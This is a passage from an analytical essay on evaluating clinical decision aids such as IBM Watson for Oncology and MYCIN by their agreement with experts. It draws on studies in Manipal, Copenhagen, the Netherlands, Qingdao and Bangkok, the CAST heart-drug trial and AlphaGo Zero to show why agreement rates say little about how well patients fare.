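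Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that a different training objective can avoid the quadratic growth in many settings. That guarantee depends on how developers train the software, so someone who knows only the finished program's mismatch rate still cannot rule out quadratic growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as milder when the choices are discrete, as in picking a drug. In some continuous tasks, such as controlling a robot's movements, errors can grow exponentially no matter how developers change the learning procedure.

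A doctor who sees the patient between decisions can often catch an early mistake, so compounding errors are probably a modest problem for an aid that a hospital consults now and then. Software that acts alone for long stretches has no such check. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, treats steady compounding as a useful starting model that real agents often depart from. In one test it covers, language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. A low error rate per step would not have been enough to predict which runs would fail.

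### The cap on gains

The rate of disagreement limits how often an aid's choices can be better than the experts', as well as how often they can be worse. An aid that chooses the same treatment as the experts in 93% of cases can improve on their choices in at most 7%, and an aid that always agrees with them cannot improve on their choices at all.

A high agreement rate is an awkward selling point for software that is also supposed to catch experts' mistakes. OncLive's *IBM's Watson Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test*, a news report on the Manipal study, credits Watson with helping to control costs because it "helps to eliminate bias and errors". If Watson disagreed with the board in only 10% of cases, it could have corrected at most 10% of treatment choices, and that many only if it was right and the board was wrong every time. It might still have saved the specialists time, but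 a study would have to measure that separately.

Tupasela and Di Nucci use four hypothetical scenarios to show how little an agreement rate reveals about quality.

| | The oncologists' choices are good | The oncologists' choices are poor |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | The aid confirms what they already knew | The aid repeats their mistakes, and nobody notices |
| **Low agreement** | Following the aid harms patients | Following the aid saves lives |

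An agreement rate shows how often a hospital's oncologists and the decision aid choose the same treatment, but only evidence about outcomes can show whether those treatments are good. Tupasela and Di Nucci worry particularly about high agreement on poor treatments, because it gives the oncologists a false sense of security and leads the developers to believe that their software is right. When agreement is low, the doctors have to decide whether to trust themselves or the aid, often without the information they need to judge its suggestion. The developers cannot tell whether the software missed some evidence, miscalculated or weighed the patient's priorities differently.

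Tupasela and Di Nucci acknowledge that the scenarios are simplified. They leave out disagreements that hardly matter, which may be common in cancer care. Cases in a real hospital would also be mixed. The aid might repeat the board's mistake for one patient, correct one for another and make a new one for a third.

### Matching experts who were wrong

In the late 1980s, experts in heart medicine used a treatment that turned out to be harmful. After a heart attack, some patients have extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These beats are a risk factor for sudden death, and doctors often treated them with drugs that suppress irregular rhythms, according to Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*. It seemed reasonable to expect that fewer extra beats would mean fewer deaths.

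The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, tested this by randomly assigning patients to a drug or a placebo. It included only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, so by the measure that doctors could see, the treatment was working. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final counts for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
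|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) reports that 90% of patients on the drugs were alive after a year, compared with 95% on placebo. It concludes that doctors should not give either drug to patients who have had a heart attack and whose irregular beats cause few or no symptoms.

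A decision aid from 1988 could have perfectly matched cardiologists who prescribed these two drugs, though many cardiologists left such patients untreated or preferred other drugs. With 100% agreement, the bound would put the difference between the aid's results and those cardiologists' results at zero. That would have been correct, because the aid's patients would have died at the same raised rate, with about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients over ten months. Step 4 would have held perfectly, but step 3 would have failed. An aid that advised against the drugs would have scored badly in the same study.

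The cardiologists could hardly have noticed the problem from their own patients, and it took a trial with a placebo group to show it. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 30 such patients would expect two or three deaths in ten months if they took the drugs and one if they did not. All of the patients had recently had heart attacks, so a death would not have seemed surprising.

### Playing better while matching less

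The board game Go provides the opposite example. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from thousands of games between people. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself, starting from random moves (DeepMind, 2017).

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) compares AlphaGo Zero's network with a network of the same design trained to predict human moves. It reports a strict agreement rate for each, which is the share of positions from professional games where the network's top choice was the move the professional had played.

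| | Professional moves predicted | Results in play |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human games | 54.3% | Its player lost to AlphaGo Zero's within Zero's first 24 hours of training |
| AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 49.0% | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| Larger AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 51.3% | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Lee was the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master, which also used human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. Someone who chose between the networks by their agreement with professionals would have picked the weaker player.

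The percentages come from the networks alone, but the programs also searched ahead before each move, so the moves they made may have matched the professionals' at a somewhat different rate. The 40-day version was stronger than the 3-day version and matched professionals slightly more often, so agreement did not simply fall as play improved. It is safer to conclude that a difference of a few percentage points in agreement, in either direction, was a poor guide to strength.

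The bound allows a result like this. With agreement near 50%, about half of the moves could be improvements on the expert's, and one good move can decide a game. Silver and colleagues note that expert data may limit how well software trained to copy it can perform, a limit similar to the cap on gains.

The improvement was visible because every game of Go has a winner. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days of training, and each one produced a result to learn from. Cancer care has no such supply of results, so low agreement with experts there isn't evidence that an aid is better than they are. An aid that disagrees with a tumor board half of the time could be better or much worse than the board, and nobody can tell which without data on patient outcomes.

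### When experts' choices rest on trials

Defenders of agreement rates have a good reply to CAST. Experts in many fields of medicine now base their choices on randomized trials, so the evidence from those trials also supports an aid that makes the same choices. A drug that extends lives when a tumor board recommends it should do the same when software recommends it to the same patient. CAST itself can support this argument, because once cardiologists had stopped giving encainide and flecainide to the patients the trial covered, an aid that matched their choices would have avoided the drugs too, and its developers would not have needed to repeat the trial.

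The bound limits how much of the benefit an aid can lose. Suppose trials show that the board's treatments raise five-year survival by 15 percentage points over older ones. An aid with 95% strict agreement can lose at most 5 of those points, so at least 10 remain. With 80% agreement, it could lose up to 20 points, so the bound no longer guarantees any benefit, although the aid might still do well.

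This defense covers only patients whose treatment a trial has settled. The American College of Cardiology's conclusion applies to people with mild or no symptoms after a heart attack and is not advice about life-threatening rhythm problems. Cancer doctors often have to choose treatment for a patient who differs from those in the trials, perhaps because she is older or has weak kidneys. Trials can also be biased, as Tupasela and Di Nucci point out, and an aid that copies a biased trial's conclusions copies the bias. In fields such as politics and business, where experts' own records are often poor or unknown, there may be no trial evidence to rely on.

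A single agreement rate doesn't show which of these situations the matches come from. An aid could agree with the board on nearly every case that a trial has settled and on few of the others, or the reverse, and have the same overall rate. Evaluators could report the two groups separately. For cases with a clear trial result, they could also check the aid's advice directly against the trial, and would need the experts mainly to judge whether the trial applies to the patient. Agreement with experts adds the most information in the remaining cases, but no clear trial result supports the experts' choices there.

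### Taking expert practice to places without experts

Another defense is that the aid may be better than the care patients would otherwise get. According to OncLive, IBM expected Watson to be highly valuable to doctors in rural China who lacked the resources of centralized clinics. Some Danish doctors whom Tupasela and Di Nucci interviewed thought it might also help oncology departments with less expertise than their own. For such a hospital, software slightly worse than a leading tumor board could still be a big improvement.

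The algebra supports this under the right conditions. Let G be how much better a hospital's patients would do, on average, if an expert board chose their treatments instead of the local doctors. Following the aid then improves their average outcome by at least

G − (1 − c) × D

Suppose 50% of a rural hospital's patients now survive for five years, and 70% would if their doctors followed the board's choices. If the aid's strict agreement with the board is 90%, at least 60% would survive if the doctors followed the aid, so it would be worth having even in the worst case. If agreement is 46%, the guaranteed minimum is only 16%, well below the current 50%.

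G and c must both be right for the rural hospital, but an agreement study at a major cancer center measures neither of them there. Rural patients may arrive with more advanced cancers or fewer test results, which could change how often the aid would match an expert. Tupasela and Di Nucci question whether countries without expert panels would have access to the treatments that Watson recommends. G also includes only the benefit of choosing better treatments, so better advice will not close any part of the gap caused by late diagnosis or drug shortages at the hospital.

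The aid's choices would also matter only if the local doctors followed them. Tupasela and Di Nucci quote Coiera's response to the claim that Watson would help less experienced centers. Coiera objects that the Manipal study had no data on how agreement affects doctors' decisions or how changed decisions affect patients.

Cases where the aid would disagree with experts are more dangerous when no expert is available. A tumor board that sees Watson recommend cisplatin for Berg can overrule it, because the board has already considered her kidneys. A rural doctor who needs the aid because there is no specialist sees only the recommendation. Tupasela and Di Nucci warn that inexperienced oncologists may lack the training to examine Watson's evidence critically. Even if the aid would match a board for 90 of the doctor's next 100 patients, the doctor cannot tell which ten it would not match.

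## Whose judgment Watson for Oncology copied, and what hospitals found

By 2017, more than 50 hospitals on five continents had agreements to use Watson for Oncology, but its treatment advice came from doctors at a single hospital in New York. This made it hard to satisfy step 2 of the argument, which requires the tested cases and places to resemble those in which people will use the aid.

### How Memorial Sloan Kettering trained it

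The health news site STAT investigated the product that year, interviewing dozens of doctors, IBM executives and outside specialists. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American's reprint of the investigation, explains that Watson searched the medical literature for studies to show alongside each treatment, but the choice of treatment came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who had told the system how to treat patients with particular characteristics.

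STAT's reporters sat in on a training session about bladder cancer, in which three of the hospital's oncologists went through clinical scenarios with five IBM engineers and decided what Watson should recommend in each. In one scenario, the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cures such patients. The radiation oncologist complained that, without evidence, it was hard to know whether an option belonged in green, but the doctors had to choose anyway.

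According to Scientific American, Watson learned the doctors' treatment preferences and did not use patients' survival to choose between treatments. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that vast experience is the next best thing to randomized trials. This is a fair argument for step 3, the claim that the experts' choices lead to good outcomes. A specialist who has treated thousands of patients probably chooses better for a rare cancer than a doctor who has seen two cases. But the trainers' experience comes from treating New York patients, who are generally affluent, with the drugs available there.

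STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes slides that Andrew Norden, an oncologist and deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented inside the company in June and July 2017. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each cancer type, using "synthetic" cases of patients they had invented. The number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and the developers chose these numbers "without statistical input".

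Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it had started with real past cases in 2014, but that IBM found invented ones more suitable. Past cases reflect older standards of care, a problem the Manipal board also faced with its two-year-old decisions, and invented cases can include treatments that the hospital's actual patients did not get. These are sensible reasons, but an invented patient has no outcome to learn from and has only the complications that a doctor thought to include. According to the 2017 investigation, later bladder cancer sessions would add real cases, so the mix of real and invented cases may have varied between cancers.

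IBM's public descriptions gave a different impression. Its product information from February 2017 referred to "thousands of historical cases". In 2018, IBM senior vice president John Kelly said Watson had ingested all of Memorial Sloan Kettering's data, including "historic patients and results". At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, a doctor using Watson told patients it was like "a worldwide consultation".

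Keikes and colleagues suggest thinking of such a system as a prediction model. It predicts which treatment its trainers would recommend, and a test in another country checks whether the prediction also holds for the experts there. The agreement rate at Manipal therefore showed how closely the board's practice resembled that of a few New York specialists, to the extent that Watson reproduced the specialists' practice. A low rate could mean that the two groups of doctors differed or that Watson copied its trainers poorly. An evaluator could separate these explanations by also testing Watson against Memorial Sloan Kettering doctors who had not trained it.

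A high agreement rate is also weaker evidence if both groups learned from the same source. Doctors in New York and Bengaluru who follow the same American guideline will agree with each other even where the guideline is wrong.

### What IBM said agreement showed

Norden defended the Manipal study when its first results came out in December 2016. In Fierce Biotech's *Study*, a news report on the results, he said the study was designed only to see how often the machine and the doctors agreed, not to prove either right or wrong. He also said that the 90% agreement rate validated the system as useful.

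The first statement is correct, but the second doesn't follow from it. An aid is useful if doctors who have it choose better treatments, or choose equally good ones with less work. Norden suggested that Watson would save doctors time by reading the literature for them. It probably couldn't do that if they disagreed with most of its advice, but the study didn't measure time.

Agreement was much lower for metastatic breast cancer, at 45%. Norden wrote in IBM's company post that "Watson wasn't wrong" in these cases, and that the care team had often overridden its well-reasoned advice because of the patient's circumstances. But the board had made its original decisions before the researchers ran the cases through Watson, so it had no advice to override. Norden also counts high agreement in Watson's favor without counting low agreement against it.

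IBM's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, a company post about studies presented at a cancer conference in June 2017, handles low agreement in a similar way. It reports agreement rates from 96% for lung cancer at Manipal to 49% for some stomach cancers at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. The post attributes the 49% to differences in guidelines and drug availability, and adds that Watson's options can still be valuable to the Korean doctors. That may be true, but it is unclear what rate would have counted as a bad result.

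Norden was more cautious in Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors on the best way*, also from June 2017. He said agreement wasn't "the ultimate endpoint we're interested in", but that IBM could measure it relatively quickly, while studies of survival would take longer.

Norden went further inside the company. According to STAT, he said in a presentation on June 26, 2017 that the agreement studies had been "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He said sophisticated customers would want evidence that Watson improved guideline compliance, costs or quality of care, and he thought the current system was unlikely to affect any of these. He also warned that a rigorous study at that point "could be embarrassing at best". Norden had left IBM by the time STAT published this and declined to comment.

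He had said publicly that agreement was only a first step, so his public and internal statements don't directly contradict each other. But a hospital manager who read IBM's posts would not have learned that one of its senior doctors thought the studies had almost no chance of going badly.

Norden also rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling Watson. He told STAT's reporters in 2017 that nobody has run a randomized trial of parachutes for paratroopers, because their value is so obvious. The comparison works poorly for cancer drugs. A parachute makes an immediate and enormous difference, and people know what happens to someone who falls from a plane without one. Two cancer treatments may differ by a few months of survival, or in a side effect that only some patients get, and individual doctors can easily miss such differences. Suppressing extra heartbeats after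 a heart attack also seemed obviously sensible until the CAST trial found that drugs used to do it increased deaths.

IBM kept citing the agreement rates after STAT's first investigation. *IBM publishes 'Get the Facts' webpage after STAT investigation*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes an IBM fact sheet from September 2017 that lists "initial concordance studies" among the reasons there was "no question" that Watson was having a positive impact on cancer care.

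### Copenhagen: 31 virtual patients

In 2017, oncologists at Denmark's leading hospital, Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen, tested Watson on 31 virtual patients. Tupasela and Di Nucci, who interviewed people involved, report that about 30% of Watson's recommendations matched current Danish best practice, about 30% were somewhat similar, and about 30% were completely different. One doctor told them the advice was "seriously flawed" in a third of cases.

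The doctor's description is a stronger claim than "completely different". The oncologists who judged Watson's departures from the right treatment had also decided what the right treatment was, so their low opinion of those departures isn't surprising. The sample was also tiny, at 31 cases. If 10 matched fully, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of full matches would run from about 19% to 50%, even if the patients had been chosen at random.

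The oncologists and IBM's team found two main reasons for the disagreement. Watson followed American treatment guidelines, and it gave more weight to American studies. The Danish doctors thought many of those studies were biased. They trusted Nordic research more, partly because Nordic cancer registries cover each country's whole population. According to Scientific American, the hospital dropped the project.

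It could make that decision without knowing whose treatments were better. If doctors think a third of an aid's advice is seriously flawed, they will have to check all of it, so the aid probably won't save them much time.

### The Netherlands: red flags against one guideline

The Dutch test by Keikes and colleagues shows how much agreement depends on the standard of comparison. It used 190 invented patients who had undergone surgery for colon cancer, and the question was whether they should have chemotherapy to reduce the risk of the cancer coming back. The Dutch guideline advises against chemotherapy for stage I, allows it for some high-risk patients in stage II, and recommends it for most patients in stage III.

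A case got a red flag if Watson recommended chemotherapy that the guideline did not support, and an orange flag if Watson only listed such chemotherapy for consideration. Keikes and colleagues then repeated the comparison using a widely used American guideline from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN).

| | Dutch guideline | US guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Red flag | 69 (36%) | 0 |
| Orange flag only | 96 (51%) | 0 |
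| No flag | 25 (13%) | 190 (100%) |

Watson's advice was the same in both columns. It suggested chemotherapy to 87% of these patients when the Dutch guideline did not support it. The American guideline supported chemotherapy for every patient to whom Watson suggested it.

Watson still did not match the US guideline perfectly. On the study's finer agreement score, scores for individual cases ranged from −4 to +12 against both guidelines, with a median of +5 for the US guideline and +3 for the Dutch one. The study flagged only extra chemotherapy, so Watson could leave out a treatment the guideline recommended without being flagged.

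The researchers built cases to cover every branch of the guideline, so a rare combination of features counts as much as a common one, and the 36% does not predict how often real Dutch patients would get a red flag. They note that studies of real patients found much higher agreement, such as 89% for colorectal cancer in Bangkok and 85% for colon cancer in South Korea. Those studies also used loose matching, and the doctors there may follow guidelines closer to the American ones.

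Keikes and colleagues say they did not decide whether Watson's advice was better or worse than the Dutch guideline. They recommend that oncologists examine each disagreement and check whether the studies Watson cites support its choice.

### Qingdao: one missing drug regimen

*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared Watson's advice with a tumor board's treatment of 235 stomach cancer patients in Qingdao, China. Watson and the board agreed in 128 cases (54.5%) under a loose definition of a match.

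Of the 107 discordant cases, 55 involved SOX, a regimen that combines S-1 and oxaliplatin. Doctors in China often follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer and use S-1, whereas the standard American regimens use fluorouracil or capecitabine. SOX was not among Watson's options. If IBM had added it as an acceptable alternative, agreement would have risen to 183 of 235 cases, or 77.9%.

This rise of 23 percentage points would have come only from a longer list of acceptable treatments, without Watson having to change its first recommendation for any patient. Tian and colleagues cite earlier research that found SOX similarly safe and effective. If that is right, about half of the disagreements made little difference to the patients, which would support step 4.

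Some of the other disagreements look more important. Eleven patients with stage IV cancer had surgery after drug treatment, but Watson recommended continuing with drugs or radiation until the disease progressed. Another 11 had chemotherapy alone, but Watson recommended adding radiation. Tian and colleagues say that radiotherapy is less accepted in China because of side effects, cost and limited equipment. A single agreement rate counts these cases the same as the 55 that differed over SOX.

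The researchers left out 63 patients whose cancers Watson did not cover. Counting them as failures would have lowered the original rate to about 43%.

### Which side was right?

None of these studies can answer that question. The Copenhagen and Dutch patients were invented, so they had no outcomes. Tian and colleagues also compared survival among real patients in Qingdao, but all 235 had received the board's treatment, so nobody knows how the 107 in the discordant cases would have done on Watson's advice.

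Trials of chemotherapy after surgery in the kinds of patients whom the two guidelines treat differently could in principle settle the Dutch disagreements. If the trials showed a clear benefit, Watson's red flags would count in its favor, but if they showed only side effects, the Dutch guideline would be right. Counting more cases would not settle the disagreements.

Other disagreements have little to do with which treatment works best. At a 2017 conference, South Korean researchers reported that the treatment Watson most often recommended for breast cancer wasn't covered by the national insurance system. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*, a 2022 review, found agreement rates for Watson between 12% and 96%. Its examples of disagreement include treatments that were too expensive, unavailable, or too aggressive or inconvenient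 for the patient. In such cases, Watson's advice could be medically correct but unusable at the hospital.

IBM answered that hospitals could adapt the system to local practice. This helps when a recommended drug is unavailable, but it also removes part of the reason to buy an aid. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok used Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, and Nan Chen, who managed its Watson program, told STAT that doctors could find the adaptation redundant because they already knew the treatments they had just put into Watson. A manager at MRDM, a Dutch company that was helping IBM bring Watson to the country's hospitals, told STAT that MRDM wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking" and was not interested in agreement.

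Chen thought the adapted system was far more valuable at UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which had no cancer specialists. Doctors there followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Chen's company owned most of the hospital, so he was not neutral, but he may well have been right that patients did better than they would have with generalists alone.

The near-100% figure from Mongolia can't support that view, though, because the doctors there took their choices from Watson. An agreement study compares the aid's choices with those of experts who decided independently.

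A specialist can at least notice when advice doesn't fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, told STAT's reporters that Watson sometimes recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy drug, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when it had, and the study Watson displayed in support was about patients whose cancer had spread there. Watson could not explain the choice. A generalist might have followed the recommendation because it came with a published study.

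### Unsafe recommendations in the internal slides

According to the slides that STAT described in 2018, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", a more serious charge than poor fit with local practice.

In the best-known example, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carried the strongest type of US safety warning, which listed fatal bleeding as a risk and advised doctors not to give the drug to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case was part of IBM's system testing and that no real patient had received the advice. The slides did not mention any patients harmed by Watson.

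Unlike in the Copenhagen and Netherlands disagreements, there is good evidence here about which side was wrong. We can tell that the drug was dangerous for this man without deciding whether Danish or American doctors are better judges of studies.

An agreement study would have been a poor way to find the error. Most samples would contain few or no patients like him. If one did appear, the evaluator would record one discordant case, the same as for a patient on SOX. Manipal's 96.4% rate for lung cancer came from 112 cases, with only four disagreements. Under loose matching, the case would even have counted as a match if Watson had recommended bevacizumab and listed the board's safer choice as an alternative.

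According to the slides, a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center also told IBM executives that the hospital had bought Watson "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases. Other doctors complained that the advice did not suit their patients. The slides blame the small number of training cases and say that Memorial Sloan Kettering's preferences sometimes differed from the NCCN guidelines. This seems at odds with the Dutch test, where none of Watson's advice was flagged as conflicting with the NCCN guideline, but that test covered one decision in one type of cancer.

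IBM disputed the report, calling it "not an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). IBM said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, some of which added national guidelines, and that its cancer and genomics products had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that Watson provided safe options and that the treating doctor had to make the final decision.

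It is hard to say how common the unsafe advice was, because STAT saw only portions of the slides. Its report does not give the number of unsafe recommendations or the number that IBM's specialists had checked, and IBM's figures measure only how widely hospitals used its products. The examples are probably real, because the slides came from a senior IBM doctor who had a strong incentive to present the product well. If the advice was unsafe for just one patient in 1,000, the doctors of about 84 patients out of 84,000 would have received it.

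### Why hospitals and IBM gave it up

By August 2018, more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or shrunk their Watson cancer projects, the Wall Street Journal found (quoted in Healthcare IT News, *IBM responds to recent Watson media coverage*). Kelly replied in IBM's *Setting the Record Straight* (2018) that some media reports "distort and ignore facts". DOTmed reports that he again cited the 93% agreement rate from Manipal. In June 2019, Song wrote that Watson for Oncology was quickly losing popularity in South Korean hospitals.

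IBM then shelved Watson for Oncology and, at the end of 2020, discontinued a related product, Watson for Genomics, according to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (New York Times, July 2021). Advisory Board's *10 years ago, IBM's Watson threatened to disrupt health care. What happened?* (2021) also describes Watson for Oncology as discontinued.

On January 21, 2022, IBM and the investment firm Francisco Partners announced the sale of data and analytics assets from Watson Health. The announcement by Francisco Partners (2022) lists products such as MarketScan and Micromedex, but not Watson for Oncology. In *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, Ridley (2022) gives the reported price as more than $1 billion. IBM had spent more than $4 billion buying health data companies.

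The withdrawal does not prove that Watson's advice was bad for patients. Lohr gives no medical reason for it, and several of the product's problems had nothing to do with the quality of its recommendations.

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient for Watson, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and sometimes paid consulting fees too. Linking Watson to a hospital's electronic records was expensive, and without a link someone had to type in the details. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week on this. STAT's reporters watched the hospital's doctors discuss a 73-year-old lung cancer patient for whom Watson recommended a regimen they had already chosen. One doctor found the background articles reassuring but said that Watson hadn't told him anything new. An evaluator measuring agreement would count this case as a success, but the hospital could reasonably question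 whether the advice was worth the price.

Updates were another problem. Mark Kris, Memorial Sloan Kettering's lead trainer, told STAT that keeping Watson current had "been a struggle". Guidelines for patients with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week of a conference presentation, but the trainers had to add new literature and cases before Watson's advice could change. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a Chinese study of Watson versions from 2017, reports that the trainers updated the database every one to two months. Although that is fairly quick for software, some patients need treatment before the next update.

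Agreement studies could detect some of these problems better than others.

| Problem | What an agreement study could show |
|---|---|
| Advice followed New York practice | A low rate where local practice differed, but not which practice was better |
| Rare unsafe advice | Perhaps one discordant case, or even a loose match |
| Doctors learned nothing new | A high rate, which looks like success |
| Advice was out of date | A lower rate, if the reference choices were recent |
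| High price, data entry, links to records | Nothing |

News reports often mention the failed Watson project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston alongside Watson for Oncology, but it was a separate product, the Oncology Expert Advisor. The hospital spent $62 million on it over four years. According to Lohr, MD Anderson switched to a new electronic records system during the project, and Watson could not access the patient data. It also had trouble interpreting doctors' notes. The failure shows how hard it was to feed patient records into the software, but it provides little evidence about whether agreement with experts was a good test of the software's advice.

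Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told Lohr that he had suggested starting with a narrower task, predicting whether a patient would react badly to a specific drug, instead of recommending cancer treatments. IBM could have checked many of those predictions within weeks or months by seeing which of the patients who took the drug had the reaction. Kohn's colleagues told him that he didn't understand.

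## Asking experts to judge advice without knowing its source

In an agreement study, every disagreement counts against the aid, even when the aid's choice was as good as the experts' or better. Evaluators can avoid this by showing experts both recommendations and asking which they would accept. But if the experts know which one came from a computer, their opinion of computers may affect their answers. Some evaluators therefore use a blinded panel, a group of experts who rate recommendations without knowing whether a person or a machine made them.

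When a blinded panel rates the advice, the argument no longer needs step 1, because the aid can differ from the clinicians and still get a good rating. The ratings also give some evidence for step 4, that the disagreements do little harm. Step 3 is still needed in a new form, that patients do well when treated according to the advice the panel prefers.

### MYCIN and the meningitis specialists

MYCIN was a program that Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s to choose antibiotics. In their first two evaluations, the reviewers knew they were judging a computer. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on these studies, reports that the reviewers approved about 75% of MYCIN's advice both times, while the developers wanted at least 90%. There were signs that the reviewers held a computer to a stricter standard than a person. One objected that it had no adequate sense of how sick the patient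 was. Nobody knew how much of a human specialist's advice the same reviewers would have approved.

The third evaluation dealt with both problems. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, used written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each chose drugs for every case. The treatment the hospital had given was the tenth prescription.

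Eight specialists from other institutions then received the prescriptions in random order and a standard format. They did not know that one prescriber was a program. For each case, they wrote their own choice and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings out of 80 | Cases (of 10) where most evaluators accepted the choice | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable organism |
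|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored 65%, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%. Without that comparison, MYCIN's score would have looked disappointing. It beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, on ten cases, so it is safer to call the program roughly equal to the specialists than better.

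The last column is closer to an outcome, because it compares the drugs with the organism that doctors eventually identified. It doesn't follow the ratings closely, since the lowest-rated specialist never missed a treatable organism and the highest-rated one did. But five of the study's seven misses came from a single case of tuberculosis, so these counts can't rank the specialists either. They also don't measure overtreatment. The county hospital's doctors missed nothing, partly because they gave several broad drugs at once, and in six of the ten cases one drug or none would have been enough.

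The evaluators often disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second antibiotic until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. A later analysis in *The Problem of Evaluation* found that two evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. Since they accepted 53.5% of all prescriptions, chance alone would produce agreement of about 50%, so kappa was only about 0.18. Averaging over eight evaluators removes some of this noise, and the student still came last.

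In the same analysis, the evaluators' own choices averaged about 70% when scored by their colleagues' ratings. Even this may be too high, because evaluators could look at the ten prescriptions before writing down their own choices. Probably no one could have reached the 90% the developers had wanted.

### Bangkok: 313 pairs of treatments

Suwanvecho and colleagues applied the same idea to cancer in their Bangkok study of Watson. They paired the treatments that patients had received with Watson's green options, hid the source of each with a code and put them in random order. Four of the hospital's own oncologists then judged by consensus the pairs in which the two treatments differed.

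| Result | Pairs | Watson's option acceptable | Clinicians' choice acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, so not reviewed | 166 | Assumed | Assumed |
| Equally acceptable | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Both acceptable, one preferred | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Only Watson's unacceptable | 47 | No | Yes |
| Only the clinicians' unacceptable | 19 | Yes | No |
| Both unacceptable | 28 | No | No |

Counting only matches would have given Watson 166 out of 313, or 53%. If the identical treatments were all sound, Watson's advice was acceptable in 166 + 21 + 32 + 19 = 238 pairs (76%) and the clinicians' in 166 + 21 + 32 + 47 = 266 (85%). The panel judged Watson's advice acceptable in about half of the 147 disagreements. The paper's figure for Watson is 70%, because it leaves out the 19 pairs in which only Watson's option was acceptable.

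The clinicians' lead of nine percentage points is unlikely to be luck. If each side were equally likely to have the only unacceptable option, a split as uneven as 47 to 19 would occur about once in a thousand studies. But the lead came mostly from lung and colon cancer. The panel favored the clinicians in 24 lung cancer pairs and Watson in ten, and it favored the clinicians in 11 colon cancer pairs and Watson in one. For breast cancer, it favored Watson slightly more often, by 26 pairs to 23.

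Nobody reviewed the 166 identical pairs, just as the selective second look at Manipal left some cases unreviewed. The panel rejected the clinicians' choice in 47 of the 147 pairs it reviewed, so it would probably have rejected some of the identical pairs too. If it had rejected 10% of them, the two rates would have fallen to about 71% and 80%. The gap between the rates would have stayed at nine points, because rejecting an identical treatment counts equally against both sides. The study is therefore better evidence of which side did better than of how good either side's choices were.

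A more serious problem is that the panel defined "acceptable" as compliant with the hospital's own practices. Clinicians who worked there would naturally comply more often than software from New York, whether or not their patients lived longer, so some of the nine points may reflect local habit. The panel also considered cost, which is a good reason to choose a treatment but isn't about the patient's health. In one lung cancer case, it rejected Watson's regimen partly because bevacizumab can cause bleeding and partly because the clinicians' option was more affordable.

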